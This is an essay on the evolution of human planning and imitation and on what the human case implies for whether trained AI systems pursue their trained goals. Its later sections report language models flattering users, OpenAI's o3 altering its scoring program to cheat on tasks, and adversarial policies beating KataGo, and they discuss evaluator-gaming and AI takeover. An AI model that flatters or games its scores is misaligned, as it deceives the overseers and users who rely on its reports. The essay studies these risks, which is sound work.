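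Boyd and colleagues use models of this kind to argue that imitation makes a population better off on average only if it also helps the population find better techniques. Imitation can help in this way when people think for themselves if the evidence is clear and copy if it isn't. If clear evidence is rare, selection can favour people who copy most of the time. Imitation can also help when people build on what they have copied. Most large changes to a good bow would ruin it, but about half of all tiny changes would improve it, so people can make it better by tinkering, even without much understanding.

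A person may also benefit from copying the most successful people without knowing why they succeed. Someone might notice that his uncle's bow shoots further and copy its thickness, its taper and the way its sinew is plaited. If only the plaiting matters, his bow still improves, even though copying the other two features made no difference.

Deliberate invention and accident often go together. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a way to steady his kayak so that he could shoot a gun from it. He trailed a line behind it, which didn't work, and then fixed a partly submerged plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder, which didn't work well either. Younger hunters copied the plate, but their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates steadied the kayak, and hunters improved the design over the next fifty years. Reimer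 had a clear goal and kept testing options, as a deliberate maximiser would, but the important improvement came by accident from the hunters who copied him.

People can also do very badly without inherited techniques. John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, and the whole crew eventually died. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. The sailors may have had lead poisoning as well as scurvy, so their failure isn't a reliable test of what people can work out by reasoning.

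The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed their older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered the kayak, the bow and the three-pronged fishing spear but could no longer make them, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced these tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. A larger group might have rediscovered how to make them, but this one did not in two generations, despite strong reasons to try.

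These cases support a specific version of the commenter's point about limited world models, which is that people who reason from scratch about a complicated technique will often do worse than people who copy it. But a planner can also decide to copy. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on King William Island half a century after Franklin, he went to the Netsilik to learn how they made clothes from animal skins, caught seals and drove their dogs. His crew survived. Unlike the naive maximiser at the berry patches, Amundsen knew the limits of his own knowledge.

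### The wheel experiment and its critics

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technique can improve without anyone understanding it better. They gave French students a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the hub. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the settings and speeds of the last two to the next student in the chain. The students' pay depended partly on how well their successors did.

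The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Students who inherited a theory about one cause of speed, such as how close the weights were to the hub, understood that cause better and the other cause worse.

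In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Rachel Kendal says that even physics and engineering students didn't find the wheel intuitive.

Critics have focused on the test of understanding. The psychologist François Osiurak recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that his team noticed students could answer "no difference" for any pair, although this was never correct. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common might have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time.

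This would make the test less sensitive, but it wouldn't completely hide a gain in understanding. If a student would otherwise have got 6 answers out of 10 right, choosing "no difference" for a random third of the pairs would reduce the score to 4. A score of 7.5 would fall to 5, so a real gain of 1.5 points would still appear as a gain of 1. A more serious challenge comes from Osiurak's team, who repeated the experiment with longer tests that left out this option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

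Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg and also scored the written theories. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs weren't related to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

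But everyone after the first person in each chain had read the previous person's theory. They could copy a good sentence without understanding it, just as they could copy a good setting for the weights, so better theories are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem.

The wheel got faster in all three experiments, but the findings differ on how much people came to understand. None of the experiments can settle what a bow-maker knows, because participants chose settings on a computer, and in Gothenburg many didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them, whereas a Hadza man has handled bows since he was a small child. He may know things about them that he couldn't put into words for an interviewer, or that help him build a bow but not answer questions about someone else's.

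Hunters also change their tools in ways that suggest some understanding. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San* describes weapons in Namibia that are much the same from village to village, but the hunters have replaced bone arrow points with metal ones and recently began to make quivers from plastic pipe. In the Kalahari, according to *Orb-web spider Argiope (Araneidae) as indigenous arrow poison of G/ui and G//ana*, hunters make arrowheads from scrap nails and wire, whereas someone copying blindly would have looked for bone. The rest of the design is the same, including a main shaft that drops off when the arrow hits, so the hunter knows to start tracking.

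Understanding may also help people copy accurately. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes the idea that people who have seen only part of a technique reconstruct the rest by reasoning. This seems to work for simple objects. In the experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket planned and built one, and those working alone improved their designs with practice. Reasoning works less well when the finished product reveals little about how to make it, as with a safe cassava meal.

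*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that San children learn toolmaking by imitating older children, while Batek parents in Malaysia correct their children's mistakes. Correction can teach a standard without explaining the reason for it, but it at least shows the child which differences matter.

Knowing why a technique works is most useful when conditions change. If the usual wood runs out, a bow-maker who knows why it works can look for another with the same properties. Harris doesn't regard reasoning and copying as rival explanations. He and his colleagues found that Hadza bow-makers understood how some important features of their bows work better than others, as we would expect if people reason where they get clear feedback and copy elsewhere.

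### Do people maximise their descendants?

The hunter who planned to catch an armadillo may have wanted only meat. Choices about having children are a more direct test of whether people aim at fitness.

In many rich countries, women have averaged fewer than two children for about fifty years. Small families could still maximise fitness if parents were investing in the next generation, since two healthy, well-educated children might eventually have more children than four poor ones. But if each of the four had two children, each of the two would need to have four to match them. In countries where fertility has stayed low, the children of the first small families have mostly had small families too, so the average couple evidently doesn't gain descendants by having fewer children, though some couples may.

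People can also pursue status so far that they have no children. Boyd and colleagues suggest that our tendency to copy prestigious people can reinforce itself until some people risk their lives climbing icy mountains or seek spiritual perfection in celibate seclusion. A monk who plans every hour of his day towards that end is good evidence that people don't maximise fitness, but he may still be maximising something else.

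Soares tests his readers' motives with imaginary offers. One would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a device that uses calculation to serve your genetic fitness equally well. In another, you would die now, and a being made from your atoms would do everything possible to spread your genes. An agent that cared only about its genes would accept both. Soares expects most people to refuse, and to notice that their reasons have nothing to do with how many descendants they would have. He grants that people love their children, but doubts they would stop loving them if the children somehow gave up their genomes.

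Tekofsky, another forum member, objected in *Some humans are fitness maximizers* that the offer of brain surgery would frighten anyone. She suggested offering a pill that makes healthy food delicious instead, and thought most people would take it. She also pointed out that some people organise their lives around offspring. They choose partners for their health and fitness as parents, and reject careers that leave no room for a family.

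One reader said he would take the pill, but to lose weight and live longer. Having more children hadn't crossed his mind. So people may accept an offer that raises their reproductive fitness without caring about it, and the choice alone doesn't reveal their goal.

Other commenters asked what someone who wanted to maximise descendants would do. A man might donate sperm as often as possible, under a dozen false identities. Some fertility doctors seem to have done something similar by secretly using their own sperm, but a commenter pointed out that none of those he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more children, although they could have paid for perhaps a dozen surrogate mothers. They took an opportunity and then stopped looking for better ones, whereas people who want money or fame usually search much harder.

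During her first pregnancy, Tekofsky began to feel that her own needs came second to those of her family line. A commenter replied that a person who had always wanted to spread her genes wouldn't have needed such a change. She would already have cared about her relatives in proportion to how closely they were related to her. Hamilton's rule weights a benefit by relatedness, which is one-half for a child and one-sixteenth for a cousin's child, so giving the same benefit to each of eight cousins' children would count as much as giving it to one of her own. Hardly any parent feels this way. The change fits an evolved love for one's own children much better than a calculation about genes.

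Tekofsky accepted the criticism and withdrew her conclusion. She had been using "optimise" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies nearly all the time but keeps one evening a week for a partner is still optimising for grades. She was right that some people optimise for offspring in this sense, but Soares's claim is about the strict sense, which neither her examples nor the doctors come close to meeting.

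She also predicted that people who put offspring first would soon be the majority, now that contraception has separated sex from having children. This depends on how many of their children share the priority. Suppose one person in a hundred has it, and that these people average 3 children while everyone else averages 1.8. If all their children inherit the priority, they will be the majority in about nine generations. If only half do, each such parent leaves 1.5 children who share it, compared with the 1.8 that other people leave, and the group's share of the population shrinks. For that share to grow, more than 60% of the children must inherit the priority. Even if it did grow, that would show only what selection favours now that people can easily avoid having children, not what it favoured in the past.

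### Why grandchildren are a poor target

People who had never heard of genes could still count grandchildren, so ignorance of biology can't be all that kept them from aiming at fitness. One forum participant supports this point from his own motives. He likes the idea of two grandchildren more than none, but a hundred seems worse to him than two, and his wish to read books affects his daily life more than any thought of grandchildren. He thinks he would have more descendants if his only desire were for as many grandchildren as possible, and that the same would probably have been true in the ancestral environment.

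Being able to count grandchildren doesn't make them useful for making decisions, though. Suppose sharing meat generously adds half a grandchild on average, and the number of grandchildren per person has a standard deviation of 5. To have a good chance of noticing the difference, someone would have to compare about 1,600 generous people with 1,600 stingy ones. Nobody in a band of thirty could do this, and most choices have a far smaller effect on the number of grandchildren.

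A planner could instead reason that sharing meat makes friends, friends help in a famine, and children who survive a famine can have children of their own. But each step adds error, and the planner has to repeat the work for every decision. Someone who likes having friends makes much the same choice with less thought. This fits the models in which selection attaches value to acts as well as to offspring, and it explains how something countable can still be nebulous in the commenter's sense.

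Some decisions affect grandchildren more obviously, such as whether to have another child or help a daughter raise hers. A strong desire for grandchildren could have guided these decisions well. But before reliable contraception, sexual desire and love for children would already have led to many of the same choices. Selection could have done little to strengthen a desire for grandchildren if it rarely changed what people did.

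This is an argument about likelihood, and other explanations remain open. The participant suggests that our ancestors may not have been intelligent enough to make such long plans, that evolution had to build on existing motives, or that no available mutation would have strengthened this one desire. The commenter's claim requires that grandchild-maximisers would have done badly. If either of the last two explanations is right, they may never have appeared, and evidence about modern families cannot show that they would have done badly.

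### What living foragers can show

Living foragers are as modern as anyone else. The Hadza language has about 1,200 speakers, and groups differ in how much of their food they hunt and gather. Ju/'hoan communities now have houses, schools and clinics. Much of their technology resembles what anthropologists recorded sixty years ago, but sixty years is short compared with the tens of thousands of years that people have probably used bows.

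The Arctic cases are even further from the conditions that shaped the human brain. People reached the Arctic Ocean only about 30,000 years ago, long after our species had appeared in Africa. Inuit seal hunting therefore shows what people can do with abilities that evolved elsewhere. It is good evidence that inherited techniques and planning work together, but we can infer little from it about which problems those abilities originally evolved to solve.

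Studies of foragers can show that people plan without schools, writing or farms, and that planning helps them get food. This is enough to reject Wallace's view that such a life makes few demands on the mind. To learn whether selection favoured planners, researchers would have to compare how many surviving children better planners left with how many others in the same group left. Comparing good hunters with bad ones wouldn't be enough, since a good hunter may have sharper eyes, stronger arms or a better teacher. Clinics complicate the comparison further because they save the children of bad planners as well as those of good planners.

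## Trained AI systems and the argument from human evolution

AI developers constantly train new systems and can test which goals they pursue, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution. A developer starts with a neural network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. The network attempts a task, a program scores the result, and a procedure called *gradient descent* adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough repetitions the network does the task well, although nobody has specified what goal, if any, it should have.

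The commenter made the remark about ancestral humans while disputing an argument by Soares and others. The argument is that training an AI for a goal may not produce an AI that wants that goal, just as selection for fitness didn't produce people who want fitness. Developers may not discover this until the AI is capable enough to get what it wants instead.

### Why an explanation is not a refutation

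*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels to restate the argument of Yudkowsky's earlier essay on rewards and planning. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to pass on its genes would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could understand these things, so selection favoured those with a slight urge to hide nuts.

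Yudkowsky and Soares therefore already accept that early brains couldn't have planned for fitness. But a note on the same page suggests that a squirrel able to do so would probably have been more competitive, because it would have chosen better hiding places. Squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70% of their nuts in the few studies the note mentions. The commenter thinks that deliberate maximisers would have done badly, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that they were hard for evolution to find. (Their note doesn't count the food that the squirrel's larger brain would need.)

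If the commenter is right, the human case should worry developers less. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to each of two views of training. On the first, training usually produces minds that want something other than the trained goal. On the second, it produces minds that want the trained goal whenever such minds would do well. Suppose also that the chance of evolved humans not pursuing fitness is 90% on the first view and 20% on the second. Seeing that humans don't pursue fitness should raise this person's confidence in the first view from 50% to about 82%. But if fitness-maximisers would have failed in the ancestral environment, humans probably wouldn't pursue fitness on the second view either. If the chance of that is also 90%, the person's confidence stays at 50%.

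The human case is then evidence neither for nor against the first view. Whatever prevented humans from pursuing fitness might also affect an AI. One participant in the forum discussion agreed that people who explicitly maximised fitness would have done worse for most of our evolution, because brains with limited energy make too many mistakes and do better with some of the right answers built in. He didn't find this reassuring, because selection favours anything that works under present conditions, and the simplest version tends to win. In a place that is always cold, "grow long fur" works as well as "grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat", and needs less genetic machinery. Training an AI on human values may similarly produce the simplest goal that matches them during training.

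### Objections to the comparison

Kaj Sotala, a forum writer, objects that evolution didn't train humans for any single goal. Selection can reward a trait and later reward its opposite. For example, it can favour bacteria that make a poison and its antidote because they kill their neighbours, but once the neighbours are immune, making the poison wastes energy and selection favours bacteria that don't make it. By contrast, AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, was rewarded for winning throughout its training. Sotala therefore expects an AI trained for one explicit goal from the beginning to be much more reliably aligned with that goal than humans are with fitness.

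He accepts a modest version of the argument, in which the same drives lead to different results when circumstances change. But he rejects the stronger claim that the human case shows an AI will go catastrophically wrong by default. He argues that most people still want roughly what their ancestors wanted, and that many still want children.

Another participant replied that the modest version is enough. A drive to breathe specifies what to do, but people have to work out how to satisfy curiosity or a fear of death. For nearly all of human history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives learned how, and began manufacturing vaccines and setting up international organisations. An AI's actions could change just as suddenly when it learned something new, even if its drives stayed the same.

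Sotala answered that our ancestors would have understood and admired people who eradicated a disease. They probably would have, but this shows only that human values have been fairly stable. If an AI's values differed from its developers' at the start, the stability of the AI's values would not be reassuring.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different part of the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Pope thinks humans made such a leap because of a peculiarity of evolution. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while the genes of its species change by one small step. In other animals, nearly all this learning is lost when the individual dies. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of it, culture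 accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

Pope argues that developers could repeat this only by building a learner whose own reward didn't include what they wanted, giving it billions of times more computing power than the process that shaped it, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. In practice, developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research, but he expects the progress to be less abrupt and to leave time for experiments.

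The reward in Pope's scenario matters for goals as well as speed. A child's brain learns from sweetness, pain and praise, but it gets no signal about how many descendants an action will lead to. Developers can directly reward the behaviour they want, and much more often.

However, more frequent rewards help only if the scores are right. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI that might learn either to help people or to get them to say that it helped. Suppose these goals lead to different answers in one training example out of a thousand, or a thousand in a million. If the scores come from people's ratings, all thousand train the AI to pursue the ratings. Pope's account of the human leap doesn't remove this problem, which can arise even if abilities improve gradually.

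### Did evolution succeed?

Jacob Cannell takes the opposite view of the human case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures evolution's success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. He adds that if cleverness usually made animals stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations. But the lack of ruins is weak evidence, because there would also be none if no other species had ever become clever enough to fail in this way.

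Cannell agrees with the commenter about direct fitness-seeking, which he says "probably would have been a stupid failure of a design". In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he explains that a brain running on 20 watts can't work out how everything it does will affect its genes, so pursuing proxies is the best it can do. He therefore sees people's ordinary desires as part of a successful design.

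His opponent in that dialogue, who posts as TekhneMakre, replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the total number of copies. The toy case near the start, in which a variant spread while everyone's fitness fell, shows how different these can be. TekhneMakre also argued that the large population is a side effect of people's other aims. People developed technology for their own reasons, technology gave them power, and for a time this led to more children. In TekhneMakre's view, what people do once they have that power shows what they want. Many use contraception, and few men are eager to donate sperm.

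Cannell thinks the choice of measure doesn't matter, because humans have done well by any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. TekhneMakre eventually conceded that it makes little sense to call people misaligned with evolution, since evolution doesn't plan and has no utility function. But he still held that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that tries to achieve another, which is the claim that matters for AI. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* accepts that human drives have led to billions of people so far, but raises the question of whether those drives work only in surroundings similar enough to those of our ancestors.

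Cannell also argues that a population can be well aligned even if hardly any of its members are. Suppose each AI's goals have a correlation of only 0.1 with what people want, and the rest of its goals are unrelated to any other AI's. If 10,000 such AIs have equal influence and the outcome reflects the average of their goals, the unrelated parts nearly cancel, and the average has a correlation of 0.995 with what people want.

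But this depends on the AIs having different faults. If half the variance in the unrelated part is common to all of them, the correlation is only 0.14, and adding more AIs barely raises it. AIs trained by similar methods on similar data might well share faults, just as the forager who misjudged the whole season overrated every berry patch. Cannell says that the comparison fails if a single AI takes over the world. He likens this to one medieval person gaining magical powers, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still be reasonably good for human genetic fitness, which he considers far too risky.

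### Wanting an outcome or wanting a high score

Developers who can't state a goal exactly might give an AI an evaluator instead, such as a model of a wise person's judgement, and have it look for the plan that the evaluator rates highest. The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks this is a mistake. To explain why, he compares a boy who wants to work hard at school with a boy who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard.

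At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans that involve him a little too highly, so the second boy starts spending more time near the gym. As he grows cleverer, he looks for larger errors in her ratings, until he finds some meaningless display that would make her give him a perfect rating. The first boy has no reason to seek such a display because it isn't work.

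Turner thinks people resemble the first boy. Someone deciding how to spend the day with his brother may think of five plans and pick the one that sounds most fun. He uses his judgement to compare them, but he isn't searching for whatever plan would get the highest possible rating from it. In Turner's account, a value is a collection of many small influences on decisions. Someone who likes sweets may buy them when he is hungry and think of them when he passes a shop, and he would still like them if one of these tendencies disappeared. So values don't have to be perfect in the way that an evaluator under attack does.

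The laboratory evidence fits part of this account, since people usually compare only the few options that come to mind. It is harder to tell whether they want outcomes or good feelings, as the answers about Nozick's machine showed. One forum participant with a background in neuroscience thinks people do pursue reward, but inefficiently, and would pursue it more consistently if they were more rational.

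Considering only a few plans reduces the danger, as it did with the disguised berry patches, whereas the second boy goes looking for plans that fool the evaluator. But if one conceivable plan in 10,000 is bad but looks wonderful, an AI that made a million decisions and considered five plans for each would still be fooled about 500 times.

Turner's critics also point out that training can instil the wrong value. Suppose a developer wants an AI to make diamonds and rewards it for making them, but sometimes mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones. The AI may come to value the pictures too, or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and fill the world with quartz. It doesn't have to fool any evaluator to do this. The result gets worse for the developer as the AI works harder for what it values.

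Even an AI that values diamonds has to decide what counts as one. If it owns thousands of factories, it may search for tiny savings and find a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones. Turner replies that such an AI would want to avoid deceiving itself, whereas the second boy wants to find his mother's errors. This difference is real, but the AI would be protecting its own idea of a diamond, which may not be the developer's. It may see the cheaper process as a clever way to make diamonds even if the developer thinks it exploits a loophole.

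Contraception is a human example. A couple who use it have found a good way to get what they want. They aren't deceiving themselves or trying to trick an evaluator, and their choice would look like a loophole only to someone who had meant them to maximise their descendants. So Turner may be right that people value outcomes and not high scores, but that wouldn't answer Soares's argument, which is about which outcomes people came to value.

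### What training can produce

The second boy wants high ratings, but a network trained on scores doesn't necessarily have high scores as a goal. Suppose a network without memory chooses between two levers, and during training only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to choose left. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until someone retrains it, much as a cicada keeps a habit that worked in the past.

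A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to detect changes in which action is best, if its training includes many such changes. For example, suppose one lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a 1% chance each round that they swap. After a long run of successes, three failures in a row make it slightly more likely than not that the levers have swapped. A perfect reasoner would then try the other lever, and a trained network can do much the same without any further change to its weights. Training on a changing problem can therefore produce a system that switches to the more rewarding action, even though the training procedure itself doesn't predict anything.

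But the fixed rule "change levers after three failures" would often lead to the same choices. As with the suspicious warblers, behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network is reasoning. Researchers can, however, look inside a neural network and alter what they find.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its usual search. Altering the network's internal activity at squares involved in certain future moves changed its choice of the present move far more than altering most other squares did. A simple classifier could identify the best move two turns ahead from the same activity with 92% accuracy. These results come from selected positions with one clearly best line of play, so they show that the network sometimes looks ahead but not how often.

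Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its designers trained it only on rewards and gave it no rules for planning. Bush and colleagues found that the network represented where it would move and where the boxes would go. When they changed these representations, its actions changed to match. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra computing time before moving.

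Both networks seem to pass the stricter test for deliberative maximisation, which requires an internal model that drives the choice. Rewarding good results can therefore produce planners that nobody designed to plan. But chess and Sokoban have exact rules, a fully visible board and a clear way to win, and the networks practised on an enormous number of positions. None of this resembles the poor senses and limited understanding that the commenter had in mind.

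### Strong Go programs and their opponents

Go provides a test of the commenter's point about opponents. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker through repeated games against a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

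In its most effective attack, the attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, so the attacker could win without playing Go well. Human experts learned the same trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from earlier attacks, alternately training new attackers and the defender against them, and using a different kind of network. The defences worked against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won about 78% to 91% of their games against the defended programs. Many of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

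KataGo's losses show that an opponent can defeat a very strong maximiser by finding errors in its evaluator. But the commenter also needs to show that a simpler player would have done better. When KataGo played without searching, using only its network's first choice of move, it lost nearly every game to the same attacker. Searching helped a little, so planning doesn't seem to have made KataGo easier to exploit.

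The attacker could also play as many games as it needed against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, an advantage that few ancestral rivals could have had. A human who kept losing valuable animals to the same trick would probably become suspicious after a few times.

### Language models that pursue scores

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on people's ratings and on tasks that a program can score. If people rate flattering answers highly, this training can produce a model that flatters. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes models that flattered users even when this fed their delusions. An AI whose goal was to help people would praise them only when praise was good for them.

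Models also cheat on tasks that a program scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. For instance, it might alter the program that measured its speed instead of doing the work. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no.

These results show that training on scores can produce behaviour that raises the score but defeats the score's purpose. They don't show that the models want high scores as the second boy wants high ratings. A model may have picked up a habit of looking for shortcuts because shortcuts worked in training. To test which explanation is right, researchers could tell a model, without retraining it, that the score now depends on something unfamiliar. A model that pursues scores should change its plans at once, while a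 model with a habit should keep taking the old shortcuts even if they no longer help.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that dogs are a better comparison for trained AI than wild animals. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and over thousands of years they have produced dogs with lower stress hormone levels than wolves. Most of these dogs rarely attack people without provocation. Developers similarly choose what a model reads and which behaviour to reward, whereas nobody chose what our ancestors' surroundings would reward.

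But people who choose the reward don't directly choose what the animal will want. In the essay's example, superintelligent dogs love having owners so much that they replace humans with better ones. People can also reward only what they notice, so a developer who relies on ratings is in a similar position to the warblers that fed whichever chick called fastest.

Training also provides far more feedback than evolution. Natural selection acts on random variations, and a whole life provides only a few births as feedback on them. Gradient descent calculates an adjustment to each weight after every batch of examples. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* estimates that evolution is at least 10,000 to 100,000 times slower in calendar time. Developers can therefore correct a fault within weeks if they can detect it.

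AI systems also differ from our ancestors in what they know when they acquire their goals. Our ancestors wanted food and sex long before anyone had a concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn in nearly the opposite order. By the time developers train a model to be helpful, it has read a great deal about human welfare. According to the essay on breeding, Claude Opus 4.5 can also define inclusive genetic fitness very well, so the explanation for why squirrels don't plan for their genes doesn't apply to it. But a model can understand a goal without pursuing it, as o3's answer about cheating showed.

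*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that, because evolution and AI training differ in so many ways, direct tests of AI systems are now much better evidence about AI than any analogy with evolution. This seems right for systems that researchers can already test. For more capable systems that don't yet exist, researchers still have to judge which of today's results will continue to hold.

The same differences limit what we can infer about our ancestors from trained systems. The Sokoban network could fail at millions of puzzles and continue training, and its designers supplied all the electricity it needed. An ancestor who planned had to survive their mistakes and find enough food for a larger brain. The network's success shows that selection can produce planners, but not that planners would have left more descendants than people who relied on habit.
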